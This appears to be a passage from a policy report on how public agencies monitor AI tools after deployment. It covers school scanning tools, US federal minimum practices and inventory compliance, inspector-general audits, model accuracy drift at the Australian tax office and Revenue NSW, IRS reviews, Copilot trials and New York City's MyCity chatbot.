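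Sequeira reports that students and parents in Kansas and Arizona have filed federal lawsuits against school districts over Gaggle, claiming that the monitoring violated their constitutional rights. Better accuracy would not necessarily answer that claim, because even a filter that made no mistakes would search every pupil's files. A court might also find an inaccurate filter lawful. A tool owner therefore has to ask whether the school should scan at all, as well as how well the scan works. Supporters of scanning argue that one timely alert can save a life. The Lawrence figures can't be used to test that claim, because they count alerts and don't show what would have happened without them.

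### Shared testing for small districts

A district with 1,000 pupils may have one person who handles AI alongside other duties, and it has too few marked essays to detect small drops in an essay grader's accuracy. A state agency or a group of districts could test tools for all of them. If 30 districts each spend 60 hours testing the same grader after an update, the total is 1,800 hours. A shared team might need 400 hours, and each district could then spend five hours testing the grader on its own essays, for a total of 550. The shared team would also have more marked essays, and a supplier is more likely to give it a test copy of a new version.

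States and groups of districts already share some of the work. California's Student Privacy Alliance lets districts use a common privacy agreement and look up which companies have signed it. Utah vets tools' privacy centrally and negotiates statewide prices, according to Dusseault and colleagues. Neither arrangement tests whether a tool's answers are right. Louisiana comes closer, because it pays for pilots of reading and maths tools and requires independent research on them. Dusseault and colleagues report positive early results but give no figures, and a pilot doesn't test later versions of a tool unless someone repeats it.

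Districts may not want much more state control. The early adopters whom Dusseault and colleagues interviewed asked states to vet tools and fund pilots. But in CoSN's broader survey, only 24% of technology leaders wanted the state to curate a set of approved options to protect pupils' safety, and 15% wanted formal requirements. Some feared that states would impose duties without paying for them. Most of the state agencies that Dusseault and colleagues studied were also reluctant to issue mandates.

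Shared tests can also miss what matters in a particular district. In a hypothetical example, a state tests an essay grader on 10,000 essays, 500 of them by pupils still learning English.

| | Correct marks before the update | Correct marks after |
|---|---|---|
| 500 essays by English learners | 450 (90%) | 350 (70%) |
| 9,500 other essays | 8,740 (92%) | 8,835 (93%) |
| All 10,000 essays | 9,190 (91.9%) | 9,185 (91.9%) |

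The state would see no change unless it reported results for each group separately. In a district where English learners write half the essays, accuracy would fall from 91% to 81.5%. That district could find the problem with a fairly small sample, because the grader would mark about 28 of 40 English learners' essays correctly instead of 36. So the shared team should look for small changes across many schools and publish results by group, while each district checks a few dozen essays from the pupils it has most reason to worry about.

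### Certification by suppliers

Certification would put most of the work on suppliers. They know when they have changed a product, have staff who understand it, and can test once for thousands of schools. A school would only need to look for the certificate.

A supplier's own statement that its product meets a standard is weak evidence that it does. Teachmate (2026), a British company whose platform more than 380,000 educators use, published an account of how it meets each of England's product safety standards. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the Department for Education develop those standards, and their experience may have made the standards more practical. The account sets out what the company promises schools, but it isn't an independent test of whether the product works as promised.

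An outside tester would be more credible, especially if the supplier couldn't choose which results to publish, but small companies may be unable to afford the testing. The Federation of American Scientists suggests an optional list of state-approved vendors and recommends helping smaller companies with the paperwork so that the list doesn't favour large ones. Districts could still buy unlisted products if they completed their own full review, which would be hardest for the smallest districts.

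Certificates also go out of date. If a model lasts 14 months, as in an earlier example, a product could change models two or three times before a three-year approval expired. A certificate would be more useful if it named the model version and test date, and lapsed when the supplier changed the model. The supplier could renew it by passing the shared team's tests again. Minor changes to the tool's instructions could get a shorter set of tests, because a full review of every edit would discourage suppliers from fixing mistakes.

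## US federal agencies: the monitoring rules and the compliance record

Federal agencies have less choice than US school districts, which can mostly decide whether to check an AI tool again after buying it. Since 3 April 2026, agencies have had to monitor their high-impact uses of AI or stop them, with exceptions for pilots and waivers. They also have to publish which safeguards each deployed high-impact tool has.

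### The seven minimum practices

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the full title of M-25-21, defines high-impact AI and contains the monitoring rules. It gave agencies 365 days to put seven practices in place.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Test for realistic conditions and plan how to reduce risks | The pass mark |
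| Impact assessment | Record the tool's purpose, data, costs and effects on people's rights, with an independent reviewer's comments | How often to update it |
| Ongoing monitoring | Test the tool and have people review it periodically, where feasible | How often, on how many cases, and what result calls for action |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the tool | How often |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm | Whether a person approves each output |
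| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Which decisions people can appeal |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they say | How to collect comments |

An agency that can't see inside a supplier's model must still test it, for example by sending it questions and studying the answers. Monitoring must be designed to detect changes to the system after deployment, including supplier updates, and changes to its data or how people use it. The memorandum sets no minimum amount of checking, so one agency might rerun 400 test questions after every update while another reads 20 answers a year. If accuracy fell from 92% to 89%, the second agency would see about 18 correct answers on average both before and after the drop.

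The memorandum comes close to requiring a tool owner. An official has to sign the impact assessment to accept the tool's risks, and OMB encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the results of using the tool. But the official doesn't have to read the monitoring results, and the memorandum doesn't specify who takes over if that person leaves.

Many of the practices came from a Biden administration memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so agencies had more than a year to prepare. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the Trump administration had kept a significant number of the practices, which agencies had been working on since March 2024.

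The test for which tools need the safeguards changed more. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the 2024 rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the current rules cover AI that is a principal basis for it. For example, if a benefits officer weighs a fraud score along with a home visit and three documents, the score may significantly influence the decision without being a principal basis for it.

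### What the 2025 inventory shows

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and labelled 445 of them high-impact. These figures leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Both totals appear in Government Executive and in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilt its counts from OMB's machine-readable file. The two sources disagree on how many agencies submitted entries (56 or 41), possibly because some agencies had no individual uses to list.

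AI Analytics also counted what agencies reported about the safeguards for the 445 high-impact uses:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
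| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeals | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

Agencies reported established monitoring for 9% of high-impact uses and gave no answer for 71%. An agency that left the field blank may still be monitoring the tool. A "yes" is limited evidence of monitoring, because OMB asks whether there is a process for ongoing monitoring, not when anyone last used it or what they found.

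Many of the blanks are also legitimate, because OMB requires these answers only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and many of the 445 were still in development or being piloted. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 high-impact uses but had only 90 in full deployment in April. If the VA left the monitoring field blank for the other 125, those uses would account for about 40% of the 318 blanks in that field.

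Tools that aren't deployed can't account for all the gaps. Brookings calculated in April that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information. That figure probably predates VA's April update, which filled in the fields for all 90 of the department's deployed uses. Those 90 make up 20% of all 445 high-impact uses, so if their entries were complete after the update, at most 80% of deployed uses could still have lacked required information.

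AI Analytics' counts are also a snapshot. OMB last updated its consolidated file on 14 April, according to Government Executive, so the counts leave out changes agencies made later in the spring and summer. OMB had told agencies to update their own inventories to reflect the April deadline, so an agency's website may be more current than the consolidated file.

Agencies differ widely in how often they apply the high-impact label. VA applied it to 215 of 367 uses, while the Department of Health and Human Services applied it to 2 of 447. Some difference is expected because VA runs hospitals, but a low count can also mean that an agency reads the definition narrowly.

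### What agencies did at the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and compared their answers with their inventories.

| Agency | What it did or reported by mid-April | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine fields for each of 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Said it had complied |
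| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short | One high-impact use, which removes personal details from documents |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Its inventory listed monitoring as in progress and independent review as not completed |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Two other uses had no information about appeals |
| Energy | Removed the high-impact label from two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Did not comment |
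| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Removed the label from a records management system | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to stop anything | Its inventory did not sort uses by risk |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Posted no update | Did not comment |

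NASA's answer shows why a spokesperson's statement is weak evidence. The agency told FedScoop that its tool had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed two of them were unfinished. The EPA was more open about its unfinished work and told FedScoop it was checking with its internal offices to confirm the status of its uses. The EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) includes a file dated 4 May, so the agency kept revising its entries after the deadline.

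Removing a label can be correct. For example, if Oak Ridge staff use Copilot only to draft emails and summarise meetings, its output isn't a principal basis for any significant decision. But outsiders can't tell from the inventory how staff use it.

Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department had classed that tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. An agency that wants less work has more reason to relabel a tool than to ask for a waiver, because removing the high-impact label ends all seven duties, while a waiver removes only the safeguards it names.

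### Homeland Security's July update

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its AI inventory in July, more than three months late. A partial government shutdown was limiting its operations when the deadline passed, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse for missing a date the department had known about. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS generally filled in the safeguards for its more than 50 high-impact uses but also changed the status of several tools.

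| Tool | Change | Explanation or safeguards in the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection's mobile identity tool for travellers | Lost its high-impact label | No reason given, and earlier safeguard entries erased |
| Consular Consolidated Database, used to screen visa applications | Lost its high-impact label | DHS described it as an advanced search function, not a principal basis for decisions |
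| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) licence plate tool | Moved from deployed to pilot | No reason given, and safeguard entries erased |
| ICE translation service | Moved from pre-deployment to deployed | DHS listed the supplier, the risks and its safeguards |
| Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", a screening tool | Gained the high-impact label | DHS described its safeguards but listed appeals as "not applicable" |
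| ICE "Hurricane Score", which estimated whether people in immigration cases would abscond | Retired after seven years | FedScoop reported no official reason |

The licence plate tool had been in operation since September 2025. Every safeguard entry that ICE erased had read "in progress", so the public lost little information about finished work. But relabelling the tool as a pilot could bring it under the exemption for small, short pilots. The tool is not a pilot if ICE agents still use it as widely as they did in March.

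The deletion of the entries for the travellers' identity tool is harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection had already described that tool's safeguards, and erasing them from the record saved it no testing. Even if the lower classification is right, readers can no longer see which safeguards the agency had or whether it has dropped any.

The translation service shows that a public inventory can be badly out of date. ICE uses the tool in immigration interviews, where a mistranslated answer could damage someone's case. The July inventory lists it as deployed since June 2025, but the previous version listed it as not yet in use. For about a year, a lawyer who checked the inventory would have had no reason to ask whether software had translated a client's interview.

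DHS also retired two other high-impact tools, a Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water and an ICE tool that screened job applications. It deleted from its inventory, without explanation, an assistant for staff who answer travellers' questions. OMB's instructions tell agencies to list a discontinued tool as retired in the next inventory, so that readers can tell a tool that is no longer used from one that was only dropped from the list. Agencies may remove entries that no longer meet the reporting criteria, but DHS didn't say that this was the reason.

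### Tools that lose the high-impact label

In the consolidated inventory, 110 uses are labeled "presumed high-impact but determined not". Each has a purpose on OMB's list of sensitive purposes, such as detecting benefit fraud, but the agency concluded that the use didn't meet the definition of high-impact. AI Analytics leaves them out of the 445.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the tools with one of the older risk labels, 175 kept an equivalent label after the change of administration and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of those 32, the agency said the tool wasn't a principal basis for a decision. Another eight tools gained the label.

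Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argues that this test is hard to apply because AI usually informs a person who then decides. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Friedler suggests asking instead whether the tool is part of the decision-making process. That test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover a spell-checker in a caseworker's word processor unless OMB exempted trivial uses.

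The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has since encouraged agencies to interpret "high-impact" narrowly in hiring. In a memo of 27 August 2026, it advised that AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants or review files before an offer generally isn't high-impact. OPM's chief information officer said some agencies had been "overly cautious", according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could strongly affect who gets a job by assessing and recommending candidates, yet still not be subject to the safeguards.

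OPM's reasoning depends on an official independently reviewing the evidence behind the tool's output. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a tool recommends 100 of them. The official reads those 100 applications carefully and hires someone, but never opens the other 900. The 900 rejections are based only on the tool's output, even though the official reviewed the evidence for the hire. If 5% of those rejections were wrong, 45 suitable people were rejected without anyone reading their applications. Under OPM's test, this use should count as high-impact unless the official also reviews the applications that the tool didn't recommend.

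### What inspectors found at three agencies

Each large federal department has an inspector general, whose office audits it from the inside but independently of its managers. The inspectors general of the Department of Agriculture, VA and the Small Business Administration (SBA) each found that their agency hadn't properly identified which of its AI tools were high-impact.

USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) concludes that the Department of Agriculture missed the April deadline for the minimum practices. The inspectors picked eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested a high impact and asked for the department's analysis of each, but the department had not carried out or documented the required reviews. The inspectors also couldn't verify that the department's 2024 inventory was complete, because it relied on the people running each tool to report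 it once a year. Of the 82 operational tools in that inventory, 73 went into use without the security authorisation that every departmental system needs.

The department agreed to fix these problems and promised a checklist for new purchases by 30 June, a department-wide rule on impact assessments by 30 September, and revised policies and security reviews by 31 December, almost nine months after the deadline. The inspectors chose the eight uses because they looked risky, so the result can't be extended to all 82, but it shows that the department lacked a reliable way to apply the label to the uses most likely to need it.

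Staff cuts may make human oversight harder at the Department of Agriculture. In October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead there, said keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer has the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let AI agents work alone only with minimal access rights, good risk management and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools.

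M-25-21 could allow the department to replace human approval with network monitoring for some uses, since it calls for suitable oversight but doesn't require a person to approve every output. But network monitoring mainly detects security problems. An agent that rejects valid farm loan applications would look normal on the network, so someone would also have to check a sample of its decisions. The inspectors' findings from May give reason to doubt that the department was ready for this change.

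VA looks like one of the most compliant agencies in the inventory, but it had not labelled its two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, as high-impact, although clinical staff used them. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports this omission and says VA had given that label to an AI note-taking tool for doctors' appointments. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers an inspection that ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

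VA's AI leaders had compared the chatbots to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot combines information into new text. They also found that the department had no way to identify which patient records staff had written with AI (FedScoop, *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, 2026). Suppose an update made a chatbot omit a drug allergy from 1 in 200 summaries, and clinicians had put 10,000 summaries written after the update into patient records. About 50 of them would be missing an allergy, and VA wouldn't know which 10,000 records to check.

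VA's leaders had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and the inspectors linked this to OMB's own call to reduce bureaucracy. VA accepted the recommendations. Under one of them, which VA OIG lists as open, the head of VA's health service is to consider whether the note-taking tool's safeguards should also apply to the chatbots.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory on 12 March 2026, six weeks late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, investigated why the SBA had published none before. From 2021 to 2023, SBA officials thought they had nothing to report, partly because they hadn't asked anyone outside the technology office. They had missed at least one tool, a model intended to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. In 2024, the SBA had an internal list of 21 uses but didn't publish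 it. Officials couldn't explain why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented their decisions.

This is the same problem as a tool owner leaving, but across a whole agency. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* recommends written procedures defining who is responsible for the inventory, and the SBA agreed. The agency had paused all its AI uses in March 2025 to review them. A year later, officials said the pause was still in effect because the seven uses in the new inventory were at an early stage.

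In September 2026, the SBA's inspector general reported that the agency still had no process for identifying high-impact AI uses. The agency's AI inventory was also missing a pilot it was running to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believes the pilot is high-impact. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

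The inspector general has the better argument, because OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. Managers can still argue that investigators, not the model, decide whom to pursue, but they would have to argue this in writing. Even if the pilot is exempt from the minimum practices, it belongs in the inventory. An agency that reports no high-impact uses, as the SBA did, may not have looked for them.

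### Lessons from AI purchases

Agencies could save themselves some of this work by sharing what they learn when they buy AI. OMB told them to do so through an online repository run by the General Services Administration (GSA). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements at Defense, Homeland Security, VA and GSA. None of the four systematically collected lessons from its purchases, because agency policies didn't require it. Even GSA wasn't prepared to contribute to the repository.

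This affects monitoring because agencies often depend on their contracts for testing rights and information. Suppose VA discovers that a supplier will provide a test copy of each new model only if the contract says so. If nobody records that, Homeland Security may sign a contract without the clause and discover the problem only after the next update. GAO recommended that all four agencies start collecting such lessons, and they agreed. GAO's sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it doesn't represent every federal purchase. But it included agencies with relatively mature AI buying, so others are unlikely to be far ahead.

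### Whether the deadline worked

One argument that the deadline worked is that agencies stopped using some tools. The Labor Department says it paused or discontinued uses that did not meet the requirements, State retired a pilot, VA withdrew four tools, and DHS later retired three high-impact ones. Another is that agencies had to disclose publicly which safeguards were unfinished. Without that requirement, outsiders wouldn't know that NASA was still developing its monitoring.

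But agencies may retire a tool because it failed a test, cost too much or had a better replacement, and they rarely explain why. The 2025 inventory lists about 9% of all uses as retired. If that is a normal yearly rate, VA could expect to lose one or two of its 94 deployed high-impact tools in the ten weeks before the deadline anyway. Losing four is more than that, but not enough to show that the deadline was the cause.

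Alternatively, the deadline may have produced mainly paperwork and new labels. Energy, the EPA and Customs and Border Protection each removed the high-impact label from tools without reporting that they had stopped using them. All three inspectors general found problems that the inventories did not show. Their reports cover only three agencies, and each office may have examined AI because it expected trouble. Still, inspectors can interview staff and request documents, so their reports are better evidence than agencies' own descriptions. On balance, the deadline seems to have improved disclosure and ended the use of some tools, but there is little evidence that it led agencies to monitor the remaining ones well.

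Usage logs would help settle the question. If ICE agents scanned as many licence plates in August as in March, moving the tool to pilot status changed only its label. Independent reviewers could also reclassify a random sample of the 110 tools that agencies decided weren't high-impact. If they disagreed with 12 of 30 decisions, roughly 28 to 60 of the 110 tools probably lack safeguards they should have.

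The best evidence would be dated monitoring results, including bad ones. If each of VA's 90 deployed tools has a 10% chance of getting noticeably worse in a year, VA should find about nine declines a year if it monitors them well. Finding none would suggest that nobody was looking closely. OMB could make these results visible by adding inventory fields for the date of the last test, its result, and what the agency did about it.

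## Audits and pilots in public agencies

Outside auditors can publish findings that an agency would rather leave out of its own reports, as the US inspectors general did. Auditors in Australia have gone further and asked whether anyone checks each model after launch.

The Australian Taxation Office says in its AI transparency statement, last updated in February 2026, that it closely monitors whether its AI delivers the intended benefits. A year earlier, the Australian National Audit Office reported that it had found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the tax office's 14 newest models. The tax office may have started monitoring them since, but its statement contains no test dates or results that would show this.

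Audits also have limits. ANAO says it is concentrating on governance while it develops the skills for more technical audits, so its findings rest mainly on records and interviews, not on tests of the models. A model's monitoring and paperwork may not reflect how well it works. Evidence can also be missing because of poor filing. The tax office's internal auditors said in March 2022 that they had identified gaps in its AI governance, but the tax office could not find their advice.

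Audit findings also go out of date. ANAO assessed the 14 models as of June 2024 and published its report eight months later. Agencies often improve their practices once they know auditors are coming. ANAO lists ten improvements it observed during the audit, including a new AI governance team, but it did not check whether the tax office had carried them out properly.

### The Australian tax office's 43 models

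In May 2024, the tax office was using 43 AI models it had built itself. One estimates whether a sold property was the seller's main home, which can exempt the sale from capital gains tax. Several others compare tax agents to find those whose clients may be underreporting income. In August, the tax office had not completed data ethics assessments, its own checks on matters such as privacy and unfair bias, for 74% of the models, or about 32. The missing assessments don't show that these models treat people unfairly.

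The auditors looked most closely at the 14 models that went into use between July 2023 and May 2024.

| What the auditors looked for | Models that had it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Approval from the business area before launch | 14 |
| A signed record that the model ran successfully | 12 |
| Evidence that users had tested it before launch | 0 |
| Technical performance measures | 1 |
| Monitoring of its effect on results, such as staff hours or revenue | 0 |
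| Ongoing checks of reliability and fairness | 0 |
| A completed evaluation | 1 |

The tax office told the auditors that technical measures are hard to develop for ten of these models because they look for patterns without learning from known right answers. That is a fair point about accuracy, but staff could still have tracked how the models' scores shifted over time, or how often reviews of flagged taxpayers found a problem. The missing evaluations are easier to excuse because none of the 14 models had been in use for a full year.

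The older models that pick out doubtful claims for work expenses had more monitoring. The tax office reported that officers changed at least one claim in 97.86% of completed reviews for one model and 99.60% for another. This measure, called the strike rate, doesn't show how many incorrect returns the models missed, and it counts a $5 correction the same as a $5,000 one.

A strike rate also needs a baseline. The model has barely helped if officers found errors in 97% of the returns they picked without it, but it has helped a great deal if they found errors in only 60%. The tax office said it set baselines before introducing the models in August 2021, but it left them out of its regular reports.

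ANAO concluded that the tax office's arrangements for AI were only "partly effective", and the tax office agreed to all seven recommendations. The office was already planning a central register of its models and a standard way to monitor them, both due in December 2026. According to its planning documents, staff without a register struggled to tell which models worked and which needed retraining or retirement. In June 2024, the project was short of money and people with the right skills.

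The tax office has published little about the project's progress. In *Speech to Australian Government Data Summit*, its chief data officer, Watson (2026), said it shouldn't deploy AI it can't explain, defend or audit, and described seven priorities for new uses. *Second Commissioner Kirsten Fish's speech at the CPA Tax Forum 2026* (Fish, 2026) reported that the tax office's models prompted taxpayers to check their returns more than 720,000 times in 2024–25, protecting an estimated $62.5 million. Neither speech mentions the register or the monitoring project. ANAO's *Australian Taxation Office*, which sets out audit priorities for 2026–27, still lists weaknesses in how the tax office monitors AI models. This may only repeat the 2025 findings, so it is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

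### A fall from 97% to 83% at Revenue NSW

Revenue NSW collects fines and debts for the Australian state of New South Wales. If someone doesn't pay, it can issue a garnishee order, which makes a bank or employer hand over the debtor's money. iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system* reports that these orders rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. The state's Ombudsman found that some orders had emptied people's bank accounts, including those of welfare recipients with no other income. In September 2018, Revenue NSW added a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable people and exclude them from these orders.

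The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Revenue NSW's administration of hardship assistance* (2025) found that the model's accuracy fell from a reported 97% in July 2021 to 83% in April 2025, or from 3 errors in every 100 people to 17. Revenue NSW tested the model regularly and had an earlier result to compare with. The Australian tax office could not show as much for its newest models. But Revenue NSW had set no accuracy target, so nobody could say whether 83% was good enough or what should happen next.

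Both figures come from Revenue NSW's own testing, though outside auditors published them. The drop is too large to be due to chance unless the tests were very small. The people with overdue fines may have changed (data drift), or the signs of vulnerability may have (concept drift). The testers may also have used a different sample or definition in 2025. Gaps that the auditors found in the demographic data the model relies on could also have contributed. The two percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

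Overall accuracy also combines two kinds of error that harm different people. Suppose 100,000 people have overdue fines and 10,000 of them are vulnerable. Both of these invented models are 83% accurate:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people it identifies | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Vulnerable people it misses | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Other people it wrongly flags | 15,000 | 9,000 |
| Total errors | 17,000 | 17,000 |

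If the model misses a vulnerable person, that person may lose money they need for rent or food. If it wrongly flags someone who can afford to pay, the state may collect the fine late or not at all. Model A costs the state more but does much less harm to people in hardship. A model that flagged nobody would still be 90% accurate while protecting no one, so Revenue NSW would need a separate target for each kind of error, such as finding at least 90% of vulnerable people.

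Staff can correct some of the model's mistakes because its output isn't a final assessment. But Revenue NSW's tests didn't compare the model's results with assessments by its own staff or by the agencies that issue fines. Revenue NSW could, for example, take 500 people whom staff had judged vulnerable and count how many the model had flagged. That test would still leave out vulnerable people who never contacted Revenue NSW, who may most need the model to work.

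The Audit Office recommended that the department responsible for Revenue NSW document its expectations for accuracy by October 2026. A target set then would give staff a reason to act on the next result, though it wouldn't show whether 83% was acceptable in 2025. Other agencies in the state may have more basic gaps. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that all ten agencies examined in a 2026 audit had an AI register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed.

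### Two reviews of the IRS

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses models to help choose which tax returns to examine. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who audits the IRS, recommended that the agency use the results of those examinations to monitor and refine the models. The inspector general also asked for a plan to measure whether several models, including one that classifies individual returns, achieve their expected benefits, and to correct any drift.

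When a model selects tax returns for examination, the results are the best evidence the IRS has of whether the model chose well. Suppose a model selects 1,000 returns a year, and examiners find unpaid tax in 600 of them the first year and 450 the next. The model may have got worse, taxpayers may have become more honest, or less experienced examiners may be missing errors. The IRS can't begin to investigate the drop unless someone connects the results to the model that selected the returns.

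Feeding audit results back into a model can also reinforce its blind spots, because the IRS never learns the right answer for returns the model doesn't select, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. The IRS can reduce this problem by examining some returns at random, as it already does in its National Research Program to estimate how much tax people fail to pay.

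This work needs staff. In March 2026, GAO reported that the IRS's research and analytics group had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The count covers only that group, and GAO doesn't say how many of the 63 monitored models already in use. The IRS intended to use more AI but had not identified which AI skills it needed or made a plan to fill the gaps.

The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from the 10 it had reported in August 2022. Of the 126, 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public could see less than half. GAO found that the IRS's AI inventory left out several tools that IRS officials said the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. Several bodies oversaw individual uses, but none managed AI investments across the agency or checked that they served its overall goals. A model could therefore have an owner without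 anyone deciding whether the agency's remaining analysts should monitor it or build a new one.

The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, but its agreement is weak evidence that it will carry them out. Three earlier GAO reports on the agency's use of AI contained 16 recommendations, and the IRS had implemented two of them by December 2025.

### Government trials of Copilot

Microsoft Copilot is a language-model assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. The UK's Government Digital Service and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency both ran large trials of it in 2024. The UK's Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot. The US state of Pennsylvania ran a similar trial with ChatGPT.

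| Trial | Participants and length | Comparison with non-users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, across government | 20,000 civil servants, three months | None | Users estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day |
| UK, Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences, three months | A small number of observed tasks | Users wrote summaries and emails faster and better, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately |
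| Australia | More than 7,600 staff, six months | None | 69% of those surveyed said they worked faster |
| Pennsylvania (ChatGPT) | 175 staff, about a year | None | Users estimated that they saved 95 minutes a day |

Most of these results are people's own impressions. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* quotes the Digital Transformation Agency's main finding, a "perceived improvement" in efficiency and quality for summarising, drafting and searching. People who like a tool may overestimate the time it saves or forget the time they spend correcting its output. The figures of 26 and 95 minutes don't show that ChatGPT is better than Copilot, because the trials involved different people, tasks and survey questions.

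The Department for Business and Trade's results are more informative, though it observed only a small sample of tasks. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had made it more productive. Both this finding and the 26-minute estimate could be right if people used the saved time for work that nobody measured. If 20,000 people each save 26 minutes a day, together they save about 8,700 hours, or the working day of more than 1,100 people. An agency could look for a saving that large in its records of letters answered or cases closed.

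A lottery would provide better evidence than a survey of time saved. If 2,000 people apply for 1,000 Copilot licences, an agency can choose the recipients at random and, after three months, have reviewers grade both groups' documents without knowing who used Copilot. The grades would also give the agency a baseline for quality, which a survey of time saved can't provide. The agency could use that baseline to check whether summaries start to leave out important facts if Microsoft later changes the model.

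Use of these assistants in Australia grew faster than the checks on them. By December 2024, more than 2,000 tax office staff were using approved generative AI tools. The tax office knew of six breaches of its policy, all reported by the people responsible. The true number could be much higher, because people who don't know they have broken a rule won't report it. During 2025, the tax office gave staff much broader access to Copilot.

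Australia's health department evaluated its Copilot rollout but left the owner of each later AI use to evaluate it. In April 2026, the department had 55 registered AI uses, 30 of them involving Copilot, according to another ANAO report. The department found that 22 uses lacked proper approval, and in June it found ten unapproved tools. It therefore couldn't be sure that the assigned owners were checking anything.

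### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions on its MyCity website. The city described it as a pilot. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that it was giving illegal advice, for example that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024) that the city was leaving it online.

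According to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), published jointly with The Markup, the city soon changed the warning on the page to call the chatbot "a beta product" and tell people to check its answers and not treat them as legal advice. The chatbot was still encouraging illegal behaviour. Mayor Eric Adams said he had given the reporters' findings to his team and told them to fix the problems.

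A warning doesn't make up for wrong answers, because a shop owner who already knew employment law wouldn't need to ask a chatbot about it. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, told The Markup that government couldn't risk losing people's trust "even one time". He was discussing an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer led to a lawsuit.

In March 2025, the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in beta testing and did not consistently answer accurately. Reporters had found the same kind of problem 21 months earlier. The technology office disagreed with all the audit's recommendations. The city might suspect political motives in the audit because the comptroller, Brad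 Lander, had run against Adams for mayor that year.

The city had kept the chatbot open to the public as a test for more than two years, and had added new subjects before the chatbot could reliably handle the first one. US federal agencies can exempt small, short pilots from some safeguards, but this one was neither small nor short. Outsiders found the chatbot's faults. If the city had set an end date and a required accuracy at the start, it would have had to decide in 2024 whether to fix the chatbot or close it.

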